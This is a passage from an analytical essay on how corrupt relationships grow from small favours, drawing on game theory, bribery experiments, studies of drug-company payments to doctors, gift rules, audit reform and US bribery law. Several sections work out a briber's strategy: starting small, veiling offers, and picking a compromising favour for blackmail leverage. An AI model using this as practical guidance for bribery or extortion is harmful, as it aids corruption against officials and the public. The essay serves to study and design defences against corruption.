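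Each month without a betrayal also makes a good partner more confident that the other is good. Suppose half of all potential partners are bad, and a bad one has a 30 per cent chance of betraying in any month. The chance that the partner is good rises from 50 to 59 per cent after one month without a betrayal, and to 89 per cent after six, when much higher stakes may be worth the risk. Watson showed that good partners can reach lasting cooperation in this way, however pessimistic they are at first.

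The stakes cannot rise too fast, however, because a bad partner who expects much more next month will wait for it. Suppose that cheating yields b times as much as a month of cooperation at the same stakes. If this month's stakes are S₁ and next month's are S₂, a bad partner prefers to cheat now only if

S₁b ≥ S₁ + δS₂b

The right side is what he gets by cooperating this month and cheating next month. With a δ of 0.9, a partner is bad if b is more than 10. If b is 15, he will cheat now only if next month's stakes are at most about 3.7 per cent higher. At that rate the stakes take about 19 months to double. If the manager plans to go straight from a coffee to a villa, this partner gains more if he accepts the coffee and waits for the villa before cheating. An undercover investigator would also wait.

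In Watson's later paper, *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), the best arrangements for the partners expose bad types quickly. Exposure is slower in the 1999 model, where partners can renegotiate as they go. This is probably because two people who have had a few good months are tempted to skip ahead to higher stakes, and a bad partner who foresees this will wait until then to cheat. A manager and an inspector who dare not write anything down probably find it hard to commit to a slow schedule.

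Parikshit Ghosh and Debraj Ray (1996) studied communities in which people can abandon a partner and find another who knows nothing of their past. Some members are short-sighted and cheat at the first opportunity, so everyone keeps the stakes low at the start of a new relationship to test the other person. Anyone who cheats and leaves is punished by having to go through this period again, so the presence of untrustworthy people helps to keep the others faithful. Similarly, a supplier who cheats one corrupt buyer may have to start again at the next firm with small favours such as coffee.

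### What a small favour reveals

The danger for a briber is often that the other party is honest. Suppose a manager wants to bribe an overseer, and one overseer in five is honest and reports corrupt offers. The manager loses 100 if a large offer is reported, but only 2 if a small one is. A lasting corrupt relationship is worth 30 to him. Starting small delays the relationship by one period, which multiplies its value by 0.9.

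- If he opens with the large offer, he can expect (0.8 × 30) − (0.2 × 100) = 4.
- If he opens with a small favour and every honest overseer reveals herself by reporting it, he can expect (0.8 × 0.9 × 30) − (0.2 × 2) = 21.2.
- If every overseer accepts the small favour, he faces the same gamble as before but one period later, and can expect 0.9 × 4 = 3.6.

A favour that any inspector would accept is safe to offer, but the manager learns nothing when it is accepted. Offering one therefore wastes a period, unless the favour also wins the inspector's affection, as the gifts in the Munich experiment seem to have done.

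Even a poor test can make starting small worthwhile, though. If a share s of honest overseers reveal themselves at the small step, starting small is worth 3.6 + 17.6s. This exceeds the 4 from opening large once s passes about 2.3 per cent, because the manager loses so much from each mistake. In the imaginary department of 1,000 inspectors described earlier, 500 of the 900 who would never take a villa refused coffee. If the same share of honest overseers revealed themselves here, starting small would be worth about 13.4.

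The manager's best choice also depends on the share of overseers who are corruptible. If every honest overseer reveals herself at the small step, he does best to offer nothing when the share is below about 7 per cent, to start small when it is between about 7 and 97 per cent, and to go straight to the large offer when it is higher.

*Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) derives a similar pattern for companies in rich countries that seek suppliers in poorer ones. A company places a trial order when the odds of success are middling, looks for another supplier when they are poor, and invests at once when they are very good. Starting small is also more likely when finding another partner is expensive. This last condition fits the meat plant, because a manager usually can't choose his inspector.

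Rauch and Watson also observe that the more closely a trial order resembles the large order to come, the more a company learns from it. By the same reasoning, a briber learns most from a favour that is already slightly improper. An inspector who accepts a ham an hour after passing a doubtful batch reveals more about herself than one who accepts a coffee on a cold morning. But the ham is also riskier to offer, so the manager has to weigh that risk against what the inspector's response would reveal.

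### Offers that can be denied

A briber can also reduce the danger by making his offer indirectly. *The Logic of Indirect Speech* (Steven Pinker, Martin Nowak and James Lee, 2008) considers a driver whom a police officer has stopped for a traffic offence. If the driver offers nothing, he gets a ticket. If he openly offers money, a corrupt officer will let him go but an honest one will arrest him for bribery. He may do better to remark that it might be simplest to settle the matter there. A corrupt officer will understand and take the money. An honest officer who understands the hint may not have enough evidence for an arrest, and so only writes the ticket.

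In the manager's case, a veiled offer could be better than starting small. Suppose that veiling a large offer cuts the manager's loss from 100 to 2 if the overseer is honest. Opening with the veiled offer is then worth (0.8 × 30) − (0.2 × 2) = 23.6, compared with 21.2 for starting small, because he avoids the delay. He loses this advantage if fewer than nine in ten corruptible overseers understand the offer. Fear of exposure may therefore lead to a large, carefully worded offer with no small favour beforehand.

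Words are easier to disguise than goods. If a manager mentions to an inspector that his villa is empty in August, nobody can prove what he meant, but the inspector will find it harder to explain spending two weeks there.

Vagueness also makes a deal harder to enforce. If neither side has said what the villa was for, an inspector who later rejects a batch can claim that she thought the villa was just hospitality. The manager may not know whether she has cheated him or misunderstood him, and he cannot complain without admitting that the villa was a bribe. A long relationship can reduce this problem, because each side learns from the other's conduct what the hints mean.

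### When a favour becomes a threat

Once the inspector has accepted a favour she could be fired for, the manager has another way to keep her loyal. He can threaten, perhaps also by a hint, to reveal it if she becomes difficult.

Suppose she would lose 50 if exposed and her monthly discount factor is 0.9. She will stay in the arrangement even if it leaves her up to 5 a month worse off, because a permanent loss of 5 a month has a present value of 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50. The manager could therefore turn the exchange of favours into extortion by no longer paying her and demanding more than she agreed to.

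A coffee that the rules allow gives the manager no such hold over her. Only improper favours do, and they also reveal the most about the person who accepts them. A manager who thinks ahead would therefore look for the smallest favour that would harm her if it became known. If he finds one, it creates a slippery-slope effect, even though her conscience may be as strict as ever.

The manager's threat to expose the inspector has to be believable, and carrying it out may also expose him. He has less to fear if the law is stricter with her than with him, as it is for American meat inspectors. The stricter law should deter inspectors from accepting favours, but it may also give the manager more power over those who do. An amnesty for inspectors who promptly report their own lapses would reduce that power.

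The possibility of blackmail does not always favour starting small. An inspector who accepts a villa on her first day is compromised at once, and more seriously than one who accepts a ham. The advantage of a small favour is that she may accept it without realising that it exposes her to blackmail.

### Collusion that grows easier with age

In 1955 the political scientist Marver Bernstein argued that regulatory agencies have a life cycle in which they start out energetically defending the public and end up protecting the industries they regulate. David Martimort's *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (1999) explains this cycle using the economics of self-enforcing deals.

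In Martimort's model, secret deals between a regulator and a firm are hard to sustain when the relationship is new and become easier as it ages. Lawmakers who foresee this should therefore gradually give an agency less discretion and more rules. On this account, an old agency's rigid procedures can be a sensible defence against collusion, even though they may look like bureaucratic decay.

The theory of moral seduction also allows for overseers who grow more lenient over time, but through judgements they make in good faith, so evidence that older agencies are more lenient would not show which theory was right. Observing what happens when a new official takes over would help distinguish them. If the leniency depended on a secret understanding, it should fall at first, because the newcomer and the firm do not yet know whether they can trust each other. If it came from pressure to please the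 firm, the newcomer would feel the same pressure and might soon be just as lenient.

### Bribery between regular partners

Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner (1999), in *An Experimental Bribery Game*, studied how a corrupt relationship develops between two people who deal with each other repeatedly. At the University of Bonn, 54 fixed pairs of participants, mostly students, played 30 rounds each. One player had the role of a firm and the other that of a public official, although the instructions did not use those words.

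In each round, the firm could pay a fee of 2 talers, the experiment's currency, to offer the official between 1 and 9 talers. If the official accepted, she received three times the amount, because money presumably means more to an official than to a large company. She then chose between an option that paid each of them 36 talers and one that paid the firm 56 and her 30.

The experiment had three versions, with 18 pairs in each. In the first, the official's choice affected nobody else. In the second, each decision in the firm's favour took 3 talers from each of the 16 other people in the session, more in total than the pair gained. The third added a 0.3 per cent chance, each time an official accepted a bribe, that both players would lose all their earnings and take no further part.

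If everyone cared only about money, nobody would pay a bribe in any version. In round 30 the official has no future payments to protect, so she would choose the option that pays her more. The firm would know this and offer nothing. The official would then have no future payments to protect in round 29 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

| Version | Average bribe offered (talers) | Rounds in which the official favoured the firm |
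|---|---|---|
| Nobody else harmed | 4.58 | 65% |
| Others harmed | 4.52 | 65% |
| Others harmed, with a risk of losing everything | 2.93 | 44% |

The players bribed anyway, and reciprocity evidently sustained relationships that self-interest alone could not. In the two versions without a penalty, the most common offer was 6 talers, which left both players with 48 if the official returned the favour. Firms that offered more tended to get more favourable decisions. Firms also offered between 2.2 and 3.4 talers more on average after a favourable decision than after an unfavourable one.

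Harm to other people made almost no difference to the amount of bribery, but the penalty reduced average offers by about 35 per cent. This was even though a pair that used bribes in all 30 rounds had only an 8.6 per cent chance of incurring it, and participants tended to underestimate such cumulative risks.

Without the penalty, bribes rose for roughly the first ten rounds, then stayed fairly stable until they fell at the very end. This is weak evidence of starting small, because the players may just have been learning how the game worked. The average would also rise if pairs went from no bribe straight to 6 talers, each in a different round. Abbink and colleagues report that most firms in these versions offered more in the second ten rounds than in the first, but that would be true whether pairs raised their bribes gradually or in a single jump.

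The game also gave firms little reason to start small. The chance of losing everything was the same for a bribe of 1 taler as for one of 9. The official could grant only one size of favour, and she seldom granted it for a small bribe. Officials often rejected small offers outright, and Abbink and colleagues suggest they may have been signalling that the amount was too low. A real briber faces a similar problem, since an official who would sell her decision for a large bribe may take offence at a small one.

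Neutral wording may have made bribery seem more acceptable than it would in ordinary life. *When and Why Contexts Predict Unethical Behavior* describes another repeated game with fixed partners, in which 250 Chinese students read one of three sets of instructions. Those who read a story about students, an adviser and a scholarship were much less likely to act corruptly than those who read abstract instructions. A story about companies bidding for business made no difference, perhaps because the students had no experience of such bidding.

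### When small steps help and when they slow things down

In *Building trust*, Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) tested more directly whether the freedom to start small helps two people who are unsure of each other. A sender repeatedly decided how far to trust a receiver, who could then return the trust or betray it. Some receivers were computer programs. The game had no fixed last round, so the reasoning that rules out bribes in the Bonn game did not apply.

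In a round of the baseline game, a sender who showed no trust earned 24 points and the receiver earned 15. The table gives both players' earnings at each level of trust.

| Level of trust | Sender, if the receiver returns it | Sender, if betrayed | Receiver, if he returns it | Receiver, if he betrays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 32 | 20 | 22 | 42 |
| Medium | 44 | 12 | 36 | 72 |
| High | 56 | 0 | 42 | 80 |

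A betrayal at low trust therefore left the sender only 4 points worse off than no trust would have, while a betrayal at high trust left the sender 24 points worse off. Senders could choose any level of trust in the gradual version of the game, but only high trust or none in the binary version. Kartal and colleagues ran four pairs of these games, varying the senders' payoffs and the chance of meeting a trustworthy receiver.

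Theory predicts that senders in the gradual version will start with low trust and raise it as long as the receiver reciprocates. Most senders' behaviour fitted one of six patterns, and the predicted one was the most common. Senders who followed it also earned more than those who did not.

But the gradual version raised the two players' combined earnings in only one of the four pairs of games. In that pair, some receivers were programs that always betrayed, and senders gained relatively little from trust. Many senders in the binary version were unwilling to take the risk, while those in the gradual version could test the receiver by risking a small amount first. In the other three pairs the risk was lower, and most senders in the binary version were willing to trust fully from the start. The option of small steps either made no difference or reduced combined earnings, since players who use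 it spend time at low stakes.

In this experiment trust harmed nobody, whereas collusion benefits the two parties at the public's expense. If the result carries over, a ban on small favours should do the most good where honest overseers are common, because potential colluders there would use the favours to find each other, and many would not dare to make an offer without them. Where nearly everyone is corruptible, a briber can safely open with a large offer, and the ban might only lead him to make it sooner.

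Other experiments on trust and coordination suggest that gradual steps can help. Hua and Watson cite a two-period experiment by Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2019), in which players who could choose the stakes started with low ones to achieve cooperation. *One Step at a Time* (2019) describes a group task that succeeds only if every member contributes. Researchers randomly assigned groups to high stakes throughout, low stakes followed by a sudden jump, or a slow increase. According to Hua and Watson, cooperation was associated with the slow increase. Of the three, the sudden jump is most like a manager offering coffee for a few weeks and then a villa.

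Starting small also takes time, which some partners do not have. Kartal and colleagues point to an experiment by Brown and colleagues (2004), in which employers and workers dealt with each other for a limited number of rounds. The successful pairs had high wages and high effort from the beginning, rather than building up slowly. When both sides know that a relationship will end, each round leaves less of it to protect, so they have less reason to raise the stakes. If an inspector is due to leave the plant in six months, a manager who wants to bribe her may have to make his large offer early or not at all.

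## Do small gifts sway professionals, and do gift rules help?

Drug companies buy American doctors a great many lunches, and since 2013 a federal law has made the companies disclose nearly all of them in a public database, Open Payments. Researchers can match this database with the prescriptions each doctor writes under Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older and disabled people. Probably no other profession has such good data on small gifts. A doctor who accepts a lunch is also in much the same position as the decision makers in the Munich experiment, because she chooses between competing products, including one sold by the company that bought the lunch, and a patient or insurer pays.

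### One meal for less than $20

In 2016 DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues examined the records of 279,669 doctors for *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries*. They checked whether doctors who had received meals from the maker of the most prescribed brand-name drug in each of four classes favoured that drug over its rivals. Meals made up 95 per cent of the payments and cost less than $20 on average.

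Doctors who had received a single meal had higher odds of prescribing the promoted drug in all four classes. The odds were 1.18 times as high for rosuvastatin, which lowers cholesterol; 1.52 times for olmesartan and 1.70 times for nebivolol, which both treat high blood pressure; and 2.18 times for the antidepressant desvenlafaxine. Desvenlafaxine made up only 0.6 per cent of prescriptions in its class, so odds 2.18 times as high would raise its share to about 1.3 per cent. Doctors who had several meals, or more expensive ones, favoured the promoted drugs even more.

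DeJong and colleagues rightly present this as an association, not proof of cause. The payment records began in August 2013 but the prescriptions covered the whole year, so doctors wrote many of them before the meal. Sales representatives also choose whom to visit. If they prefer doctors who already like the drug, those doctors will prescribe more of it whether or not the meal has any effect.

### Separating the meal from the doctor

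One way round this problem is to compare doctors with their own past. Agha and Zeltzer (2019) did this in *Drug Diffusion Through Peer Networks* for three new blood thinners between 2014 and 2016. Doctors who received payments were already prescribing more of these drugs each quarter before the first recorded payment, so companies do seem to pick promising targets, but the growth sped up afterwards. Allowing for the earlier trend, Agha and Zeltzer estimate that each quarter with a free meal raised a doctor's prescriptions of the drug by about 5 per cent. The average recipient had meals in four of the twelve quarters, which would add up to an increase of roughly a fifth.

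Colleen Carey, Ethan Lieber and Sarah Miller (2021) used a similar method for many kinds of drugs. They found no difference in trend between paid and unpaid doctors before the payment, and a small rise in prescribing in the months just after it. Newham and Valente, in *The Cost of Influence* (2022), report the effect as 1.6 per cent, while Agha and Zeltzer, citing an earlier version of the paper, report it as 4 per cent.

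Newham and Valente studied diabetes drugs and 1,720 doctors in Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont. They first estimated how likely each doctor was to receive payments, based on her patients, practice and area, and dropped those who had no close match. They then used machine learning to sort the rest into groups of similar doctors, and compared prescriptions within each group. The average payment raised brand-name prescriptions by 4.8 per cent, and the effect on individual doctors ranged from 2 to 11 per cent. It was largest for doctors with many patients on a subsidy that covers most of the price of their drugs. A doctor may find it easier to favour a company when her patient won't notice the bill, just as the Munich decision makers were more willing to favour a giver when a client bore the loss.

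The method cannot rule out some unmeasured difference between paid and unpaid doctors, though Newham and Valente calculate that it would have to be implausibly large to overturn the result. Such differences can affect results. *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs* found a link between payments and some treatments that guidelines advise against, but the link weakened once the researchers accounted for lasting differences between doctors.

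*No Free Lunch?* (Grennan, Myers and colleagues, 2025) studies doctors who work near teaching hospitals that restrict gifts. When a hospital restricts gifts, companies also change what they spend on nearby doctors whom the policy does not cover. Those doctors did not choose the policy, so differences in their exposure to it work rather like a natural experiment. An earlier version of the paper estimated that payments raised prescriptions of statins, which lower cholesterol, by 73 per cent. Agha and Zeltzer think this is so much larger than their own estimate because it covers the whole relationship between a doctor and the companies, while theirs covers one payment at a time.

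A cheap meal probably changes what doctors prescribe, usually by a few per cent. It is less clear whether this harms patients. Agha and Zeltzer found that payments increased prescriptions both to patients who should have had the drug and to patients for whom it was unsafe, and that doctors followed guidelines no more closely. But Grennan and colleagues argue that high prices and other obstacles leave too few people on statins, and that payments move prescribing closer to the right level, at great expense. In their model, patients gain overall. This argument doesn't apply to buying a meat inspector coffee, because nobody thinks that inspectors pass too few doubtful batches.

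### Does more money buy more influence?

Agha and Zeltzer estimated the effects of meals and large fees separately. The typical food payment was worth $13, and the typical fee for speaking or consulting was over $2,000. For a given drug, 0.3 per cent of doctors received such fees. A quarter with a fee led a doctor to prescribe the drug to 0.37 more patients in the study's sample, compared with 0.06 for a quarter with a meal. The typical fee was therefore worth more than 150 times as much as the typical meal, but its effect was only about six times as large.

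Companies may also pay the fees because they influence the paid doctor's colleagues. Each colleague who shared patients with the paid doctor began prescribing to only 0.02 more patients a quarter, but paid doctors had more than 60 such colleagues on average, so the total effect on colleagues was about three times the effect on the paid doctor.

Newham and Valente found no relationship between the total value of what a doctor received and how strongly she responded. In the Munich experiment, larger gifts likewise had no more influence than small ones.

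The influence of repeated visits may also build quickly and then level off. *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices*, a systematic review, describes Søndergaard and colleagues' study of drug representatives' visits to general practitioners. The first visit multiplied the odds of preferring the company's drug by 2.39 and the second by a further 1.51, but the third made no significant difference. Søndergaard and colleagues warn that representatives may have gone first to the practices most likely to adopt the drug, which would exaggerate the early figures.

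Doctors also differ in whether they respond to gifts at all. In *The role of physician altruism in the physician-industry relationship*, Huang, Li and Basu had US doctors divide money between themselves and an anonymous stranger 25 times. They classed as altruistic the 18 per cent who reliably put more weight on the stranger's payoff than on their own. The other doctors received $1,775 a year more from industry than the altruistic ones, over twice as much, and prescribed more of a drug after its maker had paid them. The altruistic doctors did not prescribe more after being paid, and in one comparison they prescribed less. Only about 48 of the 267 doctors were altruistic, so the estimates for that group are shaky. But the result fits the suspicion that people who accept gifts tend to be the people whom gifts can influence.

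### From meals to consulting fees

None of this is evidence of escalation. That would take a study that followed the same doctors over time and showed that accepting a small gift, such as a sandwich, made a later consulting contract more likely, and nobody seems to have published one.

The closest evidence on whether small gifts lead to larger ones comes from *Trends in Industry Payments to Physicians in the First 6 Years* (Han, Hogan and colleagues, 2022), which followed 45,745 doctors from the end of their training. It found that 77 per cent accepted something from industry and 9 per cent accepted at least $5,000 in a single year, the level at which the US health department sees a significant conflict of interest. Both shares rose steadily with time in practice. This is consistent with gradual escalation, but the study measured the two outcomes separately and did not test whether one led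 to the other. Doctors also become more useful to companies as they gain experience and reputation, so large payments would become more common even if early small gifts had no effect.

Differences between specialties suggest that accepting meals explains at most a small part of why some doctors receive large payments. Ninety-eight per cent of new orthopaedic surgeons and 98 per cent of new neurosurgeons accepted something, but 45 per cent of the orthopaedic surgeons received at least $5,000 in a year, compared with 25 per cent of the neurosurgeons. Among specialists in internal medicine, 75 per cent accepted something and 5 per cent reached $5,000. The two groups of surgeons were equally likely to accept something, so another factor must explain why orthopaedic surgeons were so much more likely to get large payments. Perhaps orthopaedic companies need more consultants.

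Many doctors also receive industry payments in some years but not others. According to *Trends in Nonresearch Industry Payments to Emergency Physicians Between 2016 and 2023*, only 0.8 per cent of emergency doctors received payments in every year they were eligible, and a small group received a growing share of the money.

Some hospitals forbid meals from companies but allow consulting. A better test would be to check whether doctors who started their careers at these hospitals later sign fewer large consulting contracts than similar doctors elsewhere. If they do, the meals matter, though perhaps only because that is where companies learn which doctors would be willing to consult.

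### "It affects my colleagues"

In *Of principles and pens* (2001), Michael Steinman and colleagues surveyed 105 hospital doctors in their first two years of training. Only 39 per cent thought drug promotions influenced their own prescribing, but 84 per cent thought promotions influenced other doctors, according to Public Citizen's *Drug Industry Influence on Medical Residents*.

The two figures could both be accurate. If promotions sway four doctors in ten, the other six are right to say that they are unaffected and that some of their colleagues are affected. But Newham and Valente found a positive and statistically significant effect for about 80 per cent of the doctors they studied. If trainees are at all similar, many of those who felt immune were wrong.

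The Munich decision makers judged themselves much more accurately, but they could see exactly what each product was worth to the client, so they knew when they were choosing the worse one. A doctor who picks one blood thinner over another can nearly always find a medical reason for it, and an auditor judging an ambiguous debt can nearly always find an accounting one. Both may sincerely deny a bias that shows up only in the statistics.

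The trainees also judged gifts mainly by price, and tended to approve of cheap ones whether or not they had educational value. Disapproval made little difference to what they did, since all 13 who thought free conference lunches were inappropriate had eaten them, and all 18 who objected to free pens had taken them.

### Limits on value

The US Office of Government Ethics kept the federal gift limits of $20 per occasion and $50 a year from any one source when it revised its rules in 2024. The limits date from the early 1990s, and prices have more than doubled since, so they are now much tighter in real terms.

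Suppose a contractor offers an official three $19 lunches in a year. Each lunch passes the first test, but together they cost $57, so the third fails the second test and the official must decline it or pay the full $19 herself. Without the yearly cap, the contractor could buy her $4,750 worth of lunches over 250 working days without breaking the rule. But the cap applies to each source separately, so five contractors could still give her $250 between them.

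The medical evidence suggests that such limits are too high to prevent influence. In Newham and Valente's data, the median paid doctor received three payments a year worth $30 in total. In Agha and Zeltzer's data, recipients of food or travel received an average of $148 per drug over three years, or just under $50 a year. The typical gifts in both studies would have satisfied the federal rule, yet they changed prescriptions. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* (Lexchin, 2026), a review of such remedies, argues that value limits rest on a false belief that doctors consciously decide whether to return a favour.

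That criticism is fair, but a limit can still help against gradual corruption. It allows the first coffee, but gives the official a fixed point at which to stop and a polite reason for doing so. A giver who wants to go from lunches to a weekend away has to ask her to break a clear rule.

A cap also requires someone to add up the gifts. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network, whose guidelines shape cancer treatment in the United States, limits what members of its guideline panels may receive from industry. Yet *Trends in enforcement of National Comprehensive Cancer Network financial conflict of interest* found that one panel member received $561,856 in 2016 in the categories the limit covers.

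### Bans

Ian Larkin and colleagues (2017) studied 19 American teaching hospitals that restricted visits and, in most cases, gifts from drug sales representatives. They compared the hospitals' doctors with similar doctors elsewhere, before and after each policy began. Psychiatric News (2017) reports that the promoted drugs' average share of prescriptions in their class fell by 1.67 percentage points, while the share of unpromoted drugs rose by 0.84 points. The promoted drugs had started at about 19 per cent, so they lost roughly a twelfth of their share.

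The details of the policy seem to have mattered. Eleven of the hospitals limited gifts, limited representatives' access and had a means of enforcing both. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of these, but at only one of the other eight hospitals. However, managers and colleagues at a hospital with a strict policy may also discourage dealings with the companies in other ways. The policies also limited sales pitches as well as gifts, so the results do not show how much of the influence came from the gifts.

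Some states have gone further and banned gifts. Lexchin describes research by King and Bearman on four new psychiatric drugs between 2005 and 2009, which found that the drugs' market shares were 39 to 83 per cent lower in those states. This effect is far larger than the one Larkin and colleagues found, perhaps because doctors have no settled habits with a new drug and depend more on what representatives tell them. But states chose their own laws, and those willing to ban gifts may already have had more sceptical doctors.

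Vermont's ban, which began in 2009, covers nearly all gifts, including meals. The state enforces it, and Newham and Valente cite a report that the drug company Novartis paid $36,000 over six forbidden meals. They estimate that the ban cut spending on diabetes drugs by 3.2 per cent between 2014 and 2017, and that a similar ban would have saved 4 per cent in Maine and 3.5 per cent in New Hampshire. These figures are predictions from their model, because no payment data exist from before Vermont's ban. Doctors in Maine and New Hampshire received only $27,239 in total in payments related to diabetes drugs. The draft of the paper estimates that each dollar raised drug costs by $30, so these payments would have added about $820,000. The published version, *The cost of influence* (2024), lowers the estimate to $23 per dollar, which would reduce the total to about $630,000.

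A ban may have lasting effects if it comes early in a career. Lexchin reports that doctors whose medical schools had restricted gifts later prescribed less of two out of three newly marketed psychiatric drugs. Psychiatrists who had trained under restrictive hospital policies also prescribed fewer heavily promoted antidepressants. Canadian doctors who had trained under such a policy were just as likely as their peers to meet drug representatives, though they trusted them less.

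### Disclosure

Disclosing gifts publicly is much easier to agree on than banning them, but there is less evidence that it works. After the Open Payments database began, the share of doctors who accepted payments fell between 2014 and 2018, but the total value stayed about the same. Doctors who received more than $50,000 a year continued to receive as much or more. Lexchin found no evidence that the database had changed what doctors prescribe.

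The evidence from the earlier state laws is slightly more encouraging. King and Bearman found that use of the new psychiatric drugs was lower in states with disclosure laws, though the difference was much smaller than in states with bans. Disclosure in the Munich laboratory may also have curbed only the most flagrant favouritism.

Disclosure depends on someone reading it and knowing what to do about it. A patient who learns that her doctor had a $13 lunch cannot tell whether her prescription would have been different without it. At medical conferences, according to Lexchin, speakers show the slide listing their interests for a median of two seconds. Some disclosures are false. In one study of 270 clinical guideline authors, 37 per cent declared no conflict although companies had paid them.

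Disclosure could even do harm. An adviser who expects listeners to discount her advice may exaggerate to make up for it, or feel that disclosing was all her duty required. Listeners may also trust her more for her honesty. Most of the evidence for these effects comes from experiments, so it is uncertain how often they occur in a doctor's surgery or an inspector's office. An overseer's disclosure would probably work better if it went to a supervisor who could take her off the case.

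### Rotating staff

Klaus Abbink (2004) tested staff rotation using the bribery game he and his colleagues had run in Bonn. Each official met a randomly chosen firm in every round instead of keeping the same partner. Average bribes fell by nearly half, and officials made about two-thirds fewer of the harmful decisions the bribes were meant to secure.

Rotation removes the future dealings that give each side a reason to keep a corrupt bargain. The bribery that survived rotation must have had another cause. Reciprocity is the obvious candidate, since the Munich decision makers also returned favours to strangers they would not meet again.

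Real departments cannot rotate people this fast. An inspector who moves every six months may visit the same plant more than a hundred times, which gives a manager plenty of time to get to know her. She also needs some of that time to learn how the plant works, and a newcomer is easier to fool. Rotation should therefore help most where the checking is routine and a newcomer can do it almost as well as an experienced inspector.

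### Changing who chooses and pays the checker

The most impressive reform was in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the pollution regulator. Each industrial plant there had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure its emissions. The auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates, a type of air pollution, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did.

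The researchers randomly assigned 473 plants to either this system or a new one for two years. Under the new system, the regulator's side assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated some of the measurements to check them. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants then cut their emissions, especially the dirtiest plants. Some auditors worked under both systems at once. They reported honestly on plants in the new system but continued to skew their reports on plants that had hired them, so the difference came from who employed them rather than from their character.

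Because the changes were introduced together, the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Random assignment and central payment removed the plant's power to reward a lenient auditor with more work. The repeat measurements added a risk of being caught, which might have improved the reports even if plants had still hired their own auditors. The reform did not stop a plant from offering its new auditor lunch or cash. The results were still very good, which suggests that the auditors' main motive had been to keep the client, as the theory of moral seduction would predict.

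### What the criminal law covers

An official who breaks a gift rule may lose her job, but an American prosecutor usually can't send her to prison without proving something about why she received the gift.

The main federal statute distinguishes bribes from gratuities. A bribe is something of value that a federal official corruptly accepts in return for being influenced in an official act, and it carries up to 15 years in prison. A gratuity is something she accepts "for or because of" an official act, even without a bargain, and it carries up to two years. It may only be a thank-you for something she would have done anyway.

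Neither offence covers cultivation very well. In *United States v. Sun-Diamond Growers of California* (1999), a trade association had given the secretary of agriculture tennis tickets, luggage and meals worth about $5,900. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to connect a gratuity to a particular official act, not just show that the recipient's post allowed him to be useful to the giver. The law on federal meat inspectors, which was applied to Seuss, is unusual in covering gifts with no such connection.

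A different federal statute covers state and local officials whose government or agency receives federal money, and it carries a sentence of up to ten years in prison. In 2013 the city of Portage, Indiana, bought five rubbish trucks from a local dealer for about $1.1 million. The next year the dealer paid the mayor, James Snyder, $13,000. Prosecutors called the payment a reward for the contracts and Snyder said it was for consulting, but a jury convicted him.

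In *Snyder v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this statute covers bribes but not gratuities. Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasoned that Congress was unlikely to have set a maximum sentence of ten years for local officials who accept gratuities when the maximum for federal officials is two. He also worried that a broader reading could make it a crime for a teacher to accept an end-of-term gift card. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, arguing that the statute does cover gratuities because it applies to officials who intend to be "influenced or rewarded", and a payment for a past favour is a reward.

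Whether a payment is a bribe or a gratuity depends on when the parties reached their understanding, not when the money arrived. A mayor who agrees in March to favour a dealer and collects $13,000 in December has taken a bribe. If the dealer first thinks of paying him in December, the payment is a gratuity, which this federal statute does not forbid, though state law or local rules may.

The "stream of benefits" theory, which federal appeals courts accepted in *United States v. Kemp* and *United States v. Ganim* (both 2007), lets prosecutors bring a case over a long run of small favours without matching each gift to a particular act. They need only show that the official accepted the benefits on the understanding that she would use her position for the giver as opportunities arose. The understanding can be unspoken, because otherwise, as Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote in 1992, people could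 defeat the law with "knowing winks and nods". But in *United States v. Silver* (2020), the court that decided *Ganim* added that the official must have promised to act on an identifiable question or matter, and that a general promise to be helpful is too vague.

Suppose a city health inspector eats free at a restaurant twice a week for a year and overlooks its dirty kitchen. If she and the owner both understood that the meals were in exchange for her leniency, she has taken a bribe, even though neither said so and no meal was given for a particular inspection. If she grew fond of the owner and came to judge the kitchen less strictly as a result, she probably has not, though the customers are no safer. A prosecutor has to persuade a jury that the two had that understanding, usually with circumstantial evidence, such as meals that became more lavish before each inspection or the inspector's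 efforts to hide them.

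## How did documented corrupt relationships begin?

Investigators sometimes recover enough emails, receipts and confessions to work out how a corrupt relationship began. Some of the best-documented ones started with lunches or theatre tickets, and others with an envelope of cash. In the gradual cases, it is often unclear what the small favours achieved, because the two sides were already friends or because nobody could prove that the official did anything in return.

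### Guards and prisoners

Prison guards work all day among the people they have to control, which gives inmates plenty of time to win them over. In the 1950s the sociologist Gresham Sykes studied a maximum-security prison in New Jersey with about 1,100 inmates and found that guards often ignored offences, passed on forbidden information and neglected basic security. In *La corrupción de la autoridad y la rehabilitación*, the Spanish version of his article, Sykes (1956) argues that prisoners seldom needed to bribe anyone because the job itself wore down a guard's authority.

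Part of the pressure on guards was friendship. A guard could not retreat to an office or leave unpopular orders to a subordinate. Prisoners mocked him if he was aloof and sympathised when he complained about his superiors.

The guard also depended on the prisoners. His superiors judged him by how quiet and clean his block was and thought less of him if he kept calling for help, but he was one man among hundreds of prisoners. He had few rewards to offer for good behaviour, and one of the best was to overlook minor offences. He also feared being taken hostage in a riot, when the prisoners' goodwill might protect him. Sykes heard more about this fear from the guards' wives than from the guards.

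Sykes called the third process default. Out of laziness, indifference or naivety, a guard let trusted prisoners write his reports, check cells and lock doors, until they were doing much of his job. If he later tried to take those duties back, they could use even these small lapses against him by threatening to send his superiors an anonymous note.

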